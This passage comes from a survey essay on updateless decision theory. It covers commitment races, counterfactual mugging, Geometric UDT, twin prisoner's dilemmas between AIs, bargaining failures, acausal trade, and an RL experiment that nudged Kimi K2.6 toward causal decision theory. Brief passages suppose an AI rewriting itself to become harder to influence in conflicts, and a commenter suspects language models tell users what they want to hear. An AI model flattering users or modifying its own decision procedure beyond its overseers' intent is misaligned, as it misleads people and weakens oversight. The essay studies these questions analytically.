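Commenting on the post by Macé and colleagues, a reader named Dagon objected that a commitment in Chicken is valuable only because it can't be revoked. A driver who might relent does worse against a rational opponent. If Alice thinks some opponents are irrational, she should include them in her probabilities from the start, and if she suspects that her model is incomplete, she can be somewhat cautious.

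A co-author of the post replied that a "crazy" predictor needn't be irrational. It might have unusual preferences, or have already committed itself because of a principle of fairness that Alice hasn't thought of. The co-author agreed that Alice should assign some probability to "the hypotheses I've thought of are all wrong", which might make her commit less rashly. But Dagon's proposal doesn't cover what she should do when one of those missing hypotheses occurs to her.

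Kokotajlo raised a more serious objection. If agents revise their priors when they become aware of new strategies, then each has a reason to commit to some outlandish strategy so that the others will notice it and give way, which creates another commitment race. The reply was that Alice is no worse off than if she had been fully aware from the start, since she would have swerved then too. Others gain only by making her aware of things she would have wanted to know. Kokotajlo answered that the same is true of someone who always gives in to threats, and that such a person is exploitable in the ordinary sense.

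Much depends on whether the revised prior really is a prior. If Alice would have given crazy predictors a probability of 0.05 on calm reflection, seeing a predictor dare shouldn't change that figure, so a normal predictor gains nothing by daring. The tactic works only if her considered figure is above 1/10, or if the shock of seeing the predictor dare makes her overestimate the probability. Such overestimation seems a real danger for any agent that has to invent its prior in the middle of a conflict. Still, Kokotajlo found it plausible that the proposal at least eases the problem.

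### What the joint post leaves open

The largest gap is how to set the revised prior, because Macé and colleagues assume a theory of priors and don't supply one. Reverse Bayesianism can't help Alice, because she started with only one type of predictor and so has no ratio to preserve. They mention the principle of indifference, under which each type would have a probability of one half and she should swerve. But if she had divided normal predictors into ten kinds, the crazy kind would have a probability of 1/11 under the same principle, and she should dare. They suggest that, more realistically, she might think about the evolutionary processes that could have produced her opponent. One commenter thought that questions about priors should come first, because too much depends on them.

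Kollin connected the proposal to a version of Meacham's cohesive decision theory that uses "ur-priors". Kollin takes an agent's ur-prior to be the prior it would or should have had if it had been more aware. When its awareness grows, its ur-prior changes, and so may its ranking of plans. Kollin added that Meacham had applied ur-priors to awareness growth in other work. This gives open-mindedness a respectable precedent, but the definition still needs a standard for which prior the agent should have had.

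There is also the question of whether an open-minded agent would stay that way. Macé and colleagues think it would want to become closed-minded only if at least one of three conditions held:

- Staying open-minded takes more computation.
- The agent expects that it could lead to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse.
- Others treat open-minded and closed-minded agents differently, perhaps because a closed-minded policy is easier to simulate and so makes a more effective commitment.

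The last condition is likely to hold in exactly the situations that worried them. In a commitment race, an agent benefits from being predictable and hard to influence, so an AI that begins open-minded may have a strong reason to stop being open-minded. The post leaves open when this would happen, whether agents should be open-minded about their values, and what the people overseeing an AI should do.

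### Paying forever for one coin toss

In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Demski argued for revisable priors from a different starting point. The counterfactual mugger might come back every week and ask an agent for another $100, always because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed heads, the agent would have received $10,000 for every week in which it would have paid on tails. If money always matters equally to the agent, each payment is as good a bet by its original prior as the first, so a UDT agent pays forever. By the hundredth week it has paid $10,000 for the sake of a world it knows isn't real.

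Many readers will eventually start to feel foolish, although one commenter thought UDT's behaviour here was fine. Demski objects more generally that a UDT agent may never learn what situation it is in. People who say that UDT pays the mugger assume that its prior matches the story. A realistic agent has to start with a broad prior, which gives some probability to many strange worlds, and find out which one it is in.

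One of those might be Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to act updatefully everywhere else. Suppose the prior gives Lizard World a probability of ℓ, and the reward is worth *R* dollars. An agent on Earth will refuse to pay the mugger if

$$\ell R > (1-\ell) \times 4{,}950$$

If ℓ = ½, any reward above $4,950 is enough. If ℓ is one in a million, the reward has to be above about $5 billion, but a broad prior doesn't rule out a reward that large. ℓ never goes down, however much evidence the agent collects that it is on Earth.

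Demski considered a requirement of "eventual learning". At time *t* the agent follows UDT, but with the beliefs it would have had after updating on everything up to time *f*(*t*), which can lag behind *t* but must keep advancing without limit. If *f*(*t*) always equals *t*, the agent is fully updateful, and if it stays at zero, the agent never learns. An agent with a lag of a year would pay the mugger for about a year after the toss and then stop, but it would go on paying muggers who tossed new coins. Demski used the requirement to show what UDT lacks, and didn't endorse it as a requirement of rationality.

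This goes further than the joint post. Alice revises her prior only when she thinks of something new, and the coin in week 100 is not new to her. An agent who was open-minded in the sense of Macé and colleagues would therefore keep paying.

### Is the prior worth trusting?

Demski raised the main objection through an imagined critic, who argues that UDT gives up money in one branch only when its prior contains a good reason to, such as a larger gain in another. According to the critic, an agent that learns to ignore such reasons will want to rewrite itself to stop ignoring them. Demski replied that a reason in the prior isn't necessarily a good one, and that nobody had proved that UDT agents would leave themselves unchanged either. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) have since sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of UDT in *Understanding Trust*, which weakens Demski's second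 point but not the first.

In the positive argument, we want to design an AI with our own prior but can't tell which of two candidates that is. An AI that was updateless about this question might keep compromising between the two even after it had discovered the answer, and the compromise might be catastrophic according to the correct prior. So we would want the AI to learn which prior is correct. Demski thinks we are in the same position, because we are still working out which prior we endorse.

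A commenter pointed out that ordinary Bayesian agents have trouble with strange hypotheses too. Such an agent might refuse apples all its life because its prior includes a god who rewards doing so after death. Demski accepted this but thought the problem was worse for UDT, since an updateful agent can at least lower the probability of such a god as evidence comes in. Another commenter expected worlds that reward updating and worlds that punish it to cancel out. Demski admitted to having overstated the case but doubted that everything would cancel.

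A third said more bluntly that an agent must either update and give up the strategic benefits, or not update and stay stuck with its prior. Demski's answer was that the agent should pay the mugger some of the time. Suppose the mugger comes five times and you have $500. Demski borrowed an idea from bargaining theory and multiplied your final wealth in the two branches.

| Times you pay | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
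|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The product is highest if you pay twice. The commenter objected that each payment still requires a choice between the two benefits, which is true but doesn't make the compromise a bad one.

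The reader cousin_it doubted that the argument about AI design needed a new theory. Suppose one envelope contains $100, another will cost you $10,000, and a long calculation reveals which is which. A UDT agent does the calculation and opens the right envelope, or opens neither if it runs out of time. It acts on what it finds out without changing its prior. cousin_it asked why it wouldn't treat facts about our values or our prior the same way.

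### Geometric UDT

Demski's reply to cousin_it grew into *Geometric UDT* (2025). Suppose that humans value either puppies or rainbows, with equal probability, and that an AI can quickly find out which. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If only the actual universe matters, an AI following UDT sensibly fills it with whichever one humans value.

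But human values might also cover what happens in universes other than the actual one. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors". The expected values change if people who love puppies care just as much about puppies in the world where humans turned out to love rainbows, and people who love rainbows care just as much about rainbows in the world where humans turned out to love puppies.

| Policy | Only the actual universe matters | Both universes matter |
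|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what humans don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the second column, UDT makes rainbows even after learning that humans love puppies. To prevent this, Demski treats the hypotheses as if they were parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the AI follows an updateful policy, π_b. Otherwise it chooses the policy that maximizes the product of their gains over that fallback:

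$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \prod_{i} \Big( E[u \mid H_i, \pi] - E[u \mid H_i, \pi_b] \Big)$$

Here *H*ᵢ is the *i*th hypothesis and *u* is utility. As a commenter noted, multiplying two losses gives a positive number, just as multiplying two gains does, so one has to exclude policies that yield less utility than the fallback under some hypothesis.

In the puppy case, the fallback is to make what humans value. That is worth 100 by the rainbow hypothesis and 90 by the puppy hypothesis, and no other policy does better by one without doing worse by the other, so the AI keeps to it. It gives up 5 units of expected utility to avoid the risk of losing everything under either hypothesis. An agent that chooses this way still maximizes expected utility by some prior, which Demski calls the "fair" prior, as opposed to its "honest" one. Here the fair prior gives rainbows a probability of 9/19, just low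 enough that making rainbows everywhere no longer has the higher expected utility.

A commenter replied that if we care equally about both universes, the AI *should* make rainbows, since they are easier to make. Demski agreed that this follows if an even split between puppies and rainbows is the best description of what we want. But if the split only reflects our ignorance of what we want, Demski would prefer a policy that does well by our true values, whichever they are.

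Demski acknowledges a technical weakness. If two hypotheses are exact opposites, one can gain only if the other loses, so neither can gain. The product is then always zero, and the rule ranks a policy that helps all the other hypotheses no higher than the fallback. With a very broad set of hypotheses, this could happen all the time.

The rule's verdict also depends on how one divides up the prior. If heads and tails count as separate hypotheses in the original mugging, paying gains $10,000 under heads but loses $100 under tails, so the agent refuses. If "the coin is fair" is a single hypothesis, paying gains $4,950 on average, so the agent pays. Demski had already noticed in 2024 that the tails branch gains nothing from such a bargain.

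Although Demski presents Geometric UDT as a model of some of the ideas in the joint post, it needs a list of hypotheses from the start. It can protect a hypothesis the agent thought unlikely, but not one the agent had never thought of, which was Alice's problem.

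## Would updateless AIs cooperate and bargain well?

Part of UDT's appeal is the hope that agents who follow it will cooperate where CDT agents would not. The usual test is the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent plays against someone who reasons just as it does but whom it can't contact or affect. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) argues that two agents who know they both follow FDT will cooperate, because both run the same decision procedure.

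Kollin argued in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* that any agents we are likely to meet would fail to cooperate if they used UCDT, the version of UDT built on logical counterfactuals. Agents that use UEDT, which is built on conditional probabilities, have a better chance of cooperating.

### Twins who are only similar

The payoffs in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, which *Psychological Twin Prisoner’s Dilemma* reproduces, are as follows.

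| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000 each | nothing for you, $1,001,000 for the other |
| You defect | $1,001,000 for you, nothing for the other | $1,000 each |

If both players run the same algorithm, either both get a million dollars or both get a thousand, so a UCDT agent cooperates.

Kollin objects that no real agent runs ideal UDT. Real agents have limited computing power, so they might estimate expected utilities by sampling, or use rules of thumb when planning gets too hard. Different agents will approximate UDT in different ways, so they will be running different algorithms. Kollin pictures ideal UDT as a common cause of these approximations. Each gives the ideal answer with some probability, so learning what one does is evidence about what another does, but setting the output of one does not change the output of another.

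Suppose the two choices match with probability 0.9, whichever one you make. UEDT uses that figure directly:

$$E[\text{cooperate}] = 0.9 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.1 \times 0 = 900{,}000$$

$$E[\text{defect}] = 0.9 \times 1{,}000 + 0.1 \times 1{,}001{,}000 = 101{,}000$$

UCDT holds the other agent's choice fixed. If the other agent cooperates with probability *r*, cooperating is worth 1,000,000*r* dollars, and defecting is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of *r*. Two UCDT agents therefore defect and get $1,000 each.

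With these payoffs, UEDT recommends cooperating whenever the choices match with a probability above 0.5005. Two agents aiming at UEDT might still not cooperate. They may have too little computing power to notice the correlation, and Kollin suggests that CDT-style reasoning may be a way to approximate EDT without the heavy computation needed to track every correlation. The correlation could also be weak. If two developers give their AIs a few basic principles and let them develop towards the ideal theory, small initial differences could grow into large ones. Kollin doesn't count this in UCDT's favour, because such AIs are even less likely to share an algorithm.

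The same doubt applies to Newcomb's problem. A UCDT agent takes one box if the predictor perfectly simulates it or builds an approximate model from its algorithm, because the prediction then depends on that algorithm. If the predictor is just a good psychologist, Kollin thinks UCDT might take both boxes.

### Could UCDT agents cooperate after all?

A UCDT agent might reason that it has some chance of running exactly the same approximation as the other player. If that chance is *ε*, and the other's choice is otherwise fixed, cooperating is better when

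$$999{,}000\,\varepsilon > 1{,}000\,(1-\varepsilon)$$

which means when *ε* is above one in a thousand. Kollin accepts the principle but thinks the real probability is far too small, since there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference is enough to break the link. For AIs built by different companies this seems right. Two copies of one model could pass the test easily, at least at these stakes. If mutual cooperation were worth only $1,000 more to each player than mutual defection, *ε* would have to be above one half.

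Kollin credits Caspar Oesterheld with the suggestion that an agent may follow the ideal theory exactly in easy cases, perhaps including a simple Prisoner's Dilemma, and approximate it only in hard ones. Kollin gave two replies. First, Kollin treats a decision theory as an enormous table with an act for every situation, so two agents' choices would be linked only if the agents were ideal over exactly the same set of situations. Second, the situations that matter most in the real world are messy, and few agents will handle them ideally. The second reply is more convincing. If both agents are sure to act ideally in this dilemma, it is hard to see why a difference over some unrelated situation should matter. Kollin considered dividing the table into single situations, but doubted that there is an obvious way to do so, especially if situations vary continuously.

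Perhaps there are natural ways to approximate a theory, and different agents would converge on them. Kollin thinks this helps UEDT more, because it raises the correlation between agents, while UCDT would still need their approximations to be identical. An agent with more computing power would also have to give up some accuracy to match a weaker one.

Lukas Finnveden proposed a cleverer repair. Both approximations depend on ideal UCDT, and the agents know this. So each could ask what ideal UCDT would do and choose as if it were setting the ideal theory's output, which would partly determine what the other does. Kollin tentatively concluded that two such agents would both defect. Each imagines being ideal UCDT and facing an opponent who also imagines being ideal UCDT. It expects this opponent to cooperate, as one ideal agent would with another. But the opponent is only imagining, so its choice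 isn't really tied to the ideal agent's, and the ideal agent does better by defecting. The conclusion is tentative because nobody has formalized this kind of approximation, and it isn't clear whether the agents would really affect each other's choices or only pretend to.

All these arguments assume that there is a fact about which algorithm an agent runs. A commenter on Kollin's post thought it took the rules for logical counterfactuals too seriously. In the commenter's view, we add algorithms to a causal model because they help predict what happens when we choose, and such models are "practical constructions" that may differ between agents. Charlie Steiner made a similar point to Kollin in another thread, arguing that no rule for building these counterfactuals could be independent of the agent and the question, and that an FDT agent would instead need standards for building them as required.

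A commenter on *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* showed how some small differences could be harmless. Suppose you are in a red room and your twin is in a blue one. If you swap "red" and "blue" throughout the reasoning that leads FDT to cooperate in your room, the steps are still valid, so FDT cooperates in the other room too. Similarly, translating a program into another language doesn't change its behaviour. This is a good answer to the charge that any difference breaks cooperation, but it covers only differences that leave the reasoning intact. Two approximations that simplify in different ways can't be turned into each other by relabelling, and they may give different answers.

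Levinstein and Soares write in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that an FDT agent cooperates with someone running "a close approximation" of its algorithm. Kollin could find no explanation of why a close approximation would be enough. Levinstein and Soares do acknowledge in the paper's abstract that a full specification of FDT would need a theory of logical counterfactuals and of how similar two algorithms are, but their argument for cooperation is incomplete without the theory of similarity.

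Rob Bensinger thought that exact identity was never required. Kollin had described an opponent running "AlienDT", a completely different algorithm that gives the same output as yours in this problem with probability 0.9. Kollin thought you should definitely cooperate, and didn't see how a theory built on logical counterfactuals could agree. Bensinger replied that this is why he had suggested the name *functional* decision theory (FDT) and not *algorithmic* decision theory. Suppose Alice and Bob swap source code, and Alice can verify that Bob, given her code, does whatever she does. She then cooperates, because she knows that they will either both cooperate or both defect. The details of Bob's algorithm don't matter once she knows what he would do if she cooperated or defected. Kollin asked what kind of dependence this was, since it didn't look like the kind defined in the papers on FDT.

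Bensinger's answer works for the case he describes, because Bob has read Alice's code and responds to it. In the AlienDT case, neither agent has read the other's code, and their outputs might match 90% of the time only because both algorithms tend to get this sort of problem right. The answer to "How would Bob behave if I defected?" then depends on what the question means. If it means "what would my defecting tell me about Bob?", he would probably defect, but that is the question to ask under UEDT. If it means "what would change if my output were different?", he would do what he was going to do anyway.

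Kollin didn't conclude that UEDT is the correct theory. Each theory is correct by its own standards, and there is no neutral measure of performance for ranking them. Kollin assumes that a reasonable theory should cooperate with a similar opponent. Someone who doesn't share that assumption can accept that UCDT defects, but the defection is a problem for anyone designing AIs that are supposed to cooperate.

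### Bargaining from different priors

Most real conflicts are asymmetric, and in these even two ideal agents with the same algorithm can fail to cooperate. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* considers a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one twin is a guard and the other an inmate. According to the paper, an FDT agent considers only what agents with its own observations should do, so the guard doesn't consider what the inmate should do under the same theory. Kollin's remedy is to choose a policy for both roles before learning which one you have: "if I am player 1, cooperate; if I am player 2, cooperate". This requires a prior that gives enough weight to having been in the other role.

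Soto argued in February 2024 that, more generally, updateless agents with different priors may settle on incompatible policies. Soto compared them to negotiators who each insist on their own idea of fairness.

For example, suppose two AIs have $100 to divide. Each can hold out for $70 or be ready to give way. If one holds out and the other gives way, they get $70 and $30. If both give way they get $50 each, and if both hold out they get nothing. An AI that thinks the other will give way with probability *p* does better to hold out when

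$$70p > 50p + 30(1-p)$$

so when *p* is above 0.6. If each AI's prior puts *p* at 0.8, each expects $56 from holding out and $46 from giving way. Both commit to holding out, and both get nothing.

An AI could avoid this by giving way whenever it learned that the other had committed. It would then never get less than $30, but anyone who knew this would commit first and take $70. Soto thinks every agent faces this trade-off. Letting your action depend on what you learn helps you respond well to some opponents but lets others exploit you. No rule for when to do this is best under every prior, so agents with different priors will choose different rules, and they have to choose before they find out whom they are dealing with. An agent can be updateless in some situations and updateful in others, but in each one it gives up either the benefit of responding to what it learns or protection against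 exploitation.

If the two AIs were exact twins and reasoned as UEDT does, they would split the money equally, because each would see that if it held out, the other would too. So the correlation that Kollin relies on in the Prisoner's Dilemma could also help in bargaining, but AIs with different origins and priors are the least likely to have it.

Yudkowsky replied that he didn't recognize updatelessness in Soto's picture of agents who are afraid of information. He argued that a rational agent should never fear information unless someone is specifically punishing it for having learned something, and that whoever does so should lose by it. In his view, updatelessness prevents information from harming an agent by keeping it coordinated with the versions of itself that received different information.

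Soto agreed with this account and admitted to slightly caricaturing updateless agents for a lay audience. But the trade-off remains, because an agent still has to decide which of its actions should depend on which information. Soto had seen no convincing argument that most superintelligent AIs would arrive at beliefs or ideas of fairness that let them coordinate.

Both seem to be right. Yudkowsky's point is about an agent and its own past self, and an updateless agent does as well as it can by the standards of its prior. The AIs in the example lose money because each one's prior was wrong about the other, not because either of them learned something, and following a prior doesn't correct it.

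Soto took Yudkowsky to believe roughly that superintelligent AIs would be clever enough to find a way around this. Soto replied that cleverness helps most with tasks whose difficulty stays the same. Getting better at Go makes it easier to beat a human, but not to beat a copy of yourself. Smarter bargainers can find better ways to guarantee a deal, but also better ways to get a little more than their share. Soto allowed that the first ability might grow much faster than the second, but thought this needed an argument.

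Soto also did not think that open-minded updatelessness, which revises the prior when an agent discovers possibilities it had missed, removes the trade-off. It is a way to explore which partial commitments look safest by our current understanding. A commenter replied that if an open-minded agent had specific reasons to expect punishment for its open-mindedness, it could, by its own standards, decide to stop being open-minded. Without such reasons, the commenter argued, assuming that staying open-minded does harm would be arbitrary.

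### Would an AI ignore what it values?

A more ambitious hope is that an AI might be updateless about its own values. It would then choose as if it didn't yet know which agent it was, and so give some weight to the wants of every agent it might have been, perhaps including us. One commenter thought this was the most plausible way for UDT to lead to good outcomes for humans, but stressed that it might be crazy and wasn't likely.

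Kollin found this "way too much updatelessness" and asked when and why an AI would change itself in this way. By the time it could, it would probably know what it values, and Kollin saw no incentive for it to ignore that knowledge. An AI that already knows its values is like someone in counterfactual mugging who has seen the coin land. If it judges plans by what it now wants, it only loses by giving resources to goals it might have had, unless it gets something in return.

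An updateless AI might get something in return through *acausal trade*, in which agents who can't contact or affect each other each act on their reasoning about what the others would do. Kollin thought other forms of acausal trade were more likely than one based on ignorance of one's values. Agents might simulate each other or rely on evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). ECL is the idea that in a big enough universe, many agents decide much as you do, so your helping others with different values is evidence that others are helping you. It requires little more than a decision theory that cooperates in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. UEDT can do this, but Kollin doubted that UCDT can.

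A defender might say that an AI's decision to ignore its values is evidence that other AIs will do the same, so that they all gain. Kollin answered that if the AIs' decisions are correlated closely enough for that, they could cooperate through ECL without ignoring their values. Even if an AI did choose as though it didn't know its values, its prior over the values it might have had needn't resemble the values that agents actually have, so human values might get very little weight.

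### Training a model against its own copies

The discussion so far has assumed that AIs have a decision theory and act on it, but today's language models pick up their habits of choice from training. The 2026 experiment *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* tested whether reinforcement learning (RL) would make Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, more favourable to causal decision theory (CDT). RL makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high score.

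The researchers wrote 32 versions of the dilemma without using words such as "prisoner" or "defect". In one, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to keep the standard price or cut it, and Kimi is told that the other stallholder is another instance of Kimi reading the same sheet. In the basic version, each gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the other loses 1.

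At each training step, Kimi answered each prompt 16 times. Each answer's score was the average number of points it would earn against the other answers in its group, and the training reinforced answers that scored above the group's average. Suppose 90% of a large group cooperates. A cooperator then scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, a defector scores 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the group's average is 0.9. The training therefore favours defecting, even though everyone's score falls as defection spreads. The training compares each answer with the alternatives while holding the other answers fixed, which is how CDT compares acts.

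After 70 steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory, in a test with 1,000 samples. On the 130 attitude questions in DTBench, a decision theory benchmark, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way.

Earlier theoretical work had predicted that standard reinforcement learning would lead to defection, as it did with Kimi. The new finding is that Kimi's abstract opinions also changed. Those opinions are harder to interpret. One commenter suspected that models tell users what they seem to want to hear, and that anyone who asks about FDT probably favors it. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100.

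Defecting isn't clearly a mistake in this set-up either, even for an EDT agent. The copies share a probability of cooperating, but each answer is a separate draw. An agent that knew this probability exactly would learn nothing about its copy from its own choice, and so would defect. With the basic payoffs, cooperating is better by EDT's standards only if the choices match more than three quarters of the time. An agent that initially thought every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely would expect them to match only two thirds of the time.

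The researchers chose a simple environment to make the effect easy to detect, and they have no good estimate of its size in ordinary training. Companies are unlikely to train models on dilemmas as plain as these, and further training might easily reverse the change. Scoring copies by their combined total would reward mutual cooperation instead, and one of the researchers thought companies probably do this when they train agents to work in teams. DTBench doesn't yet have questions that separate updateless theories from updateful ones, so the experiment is evidence about whether AIs will cooperate with their copies, but not about whether they will be updateless.
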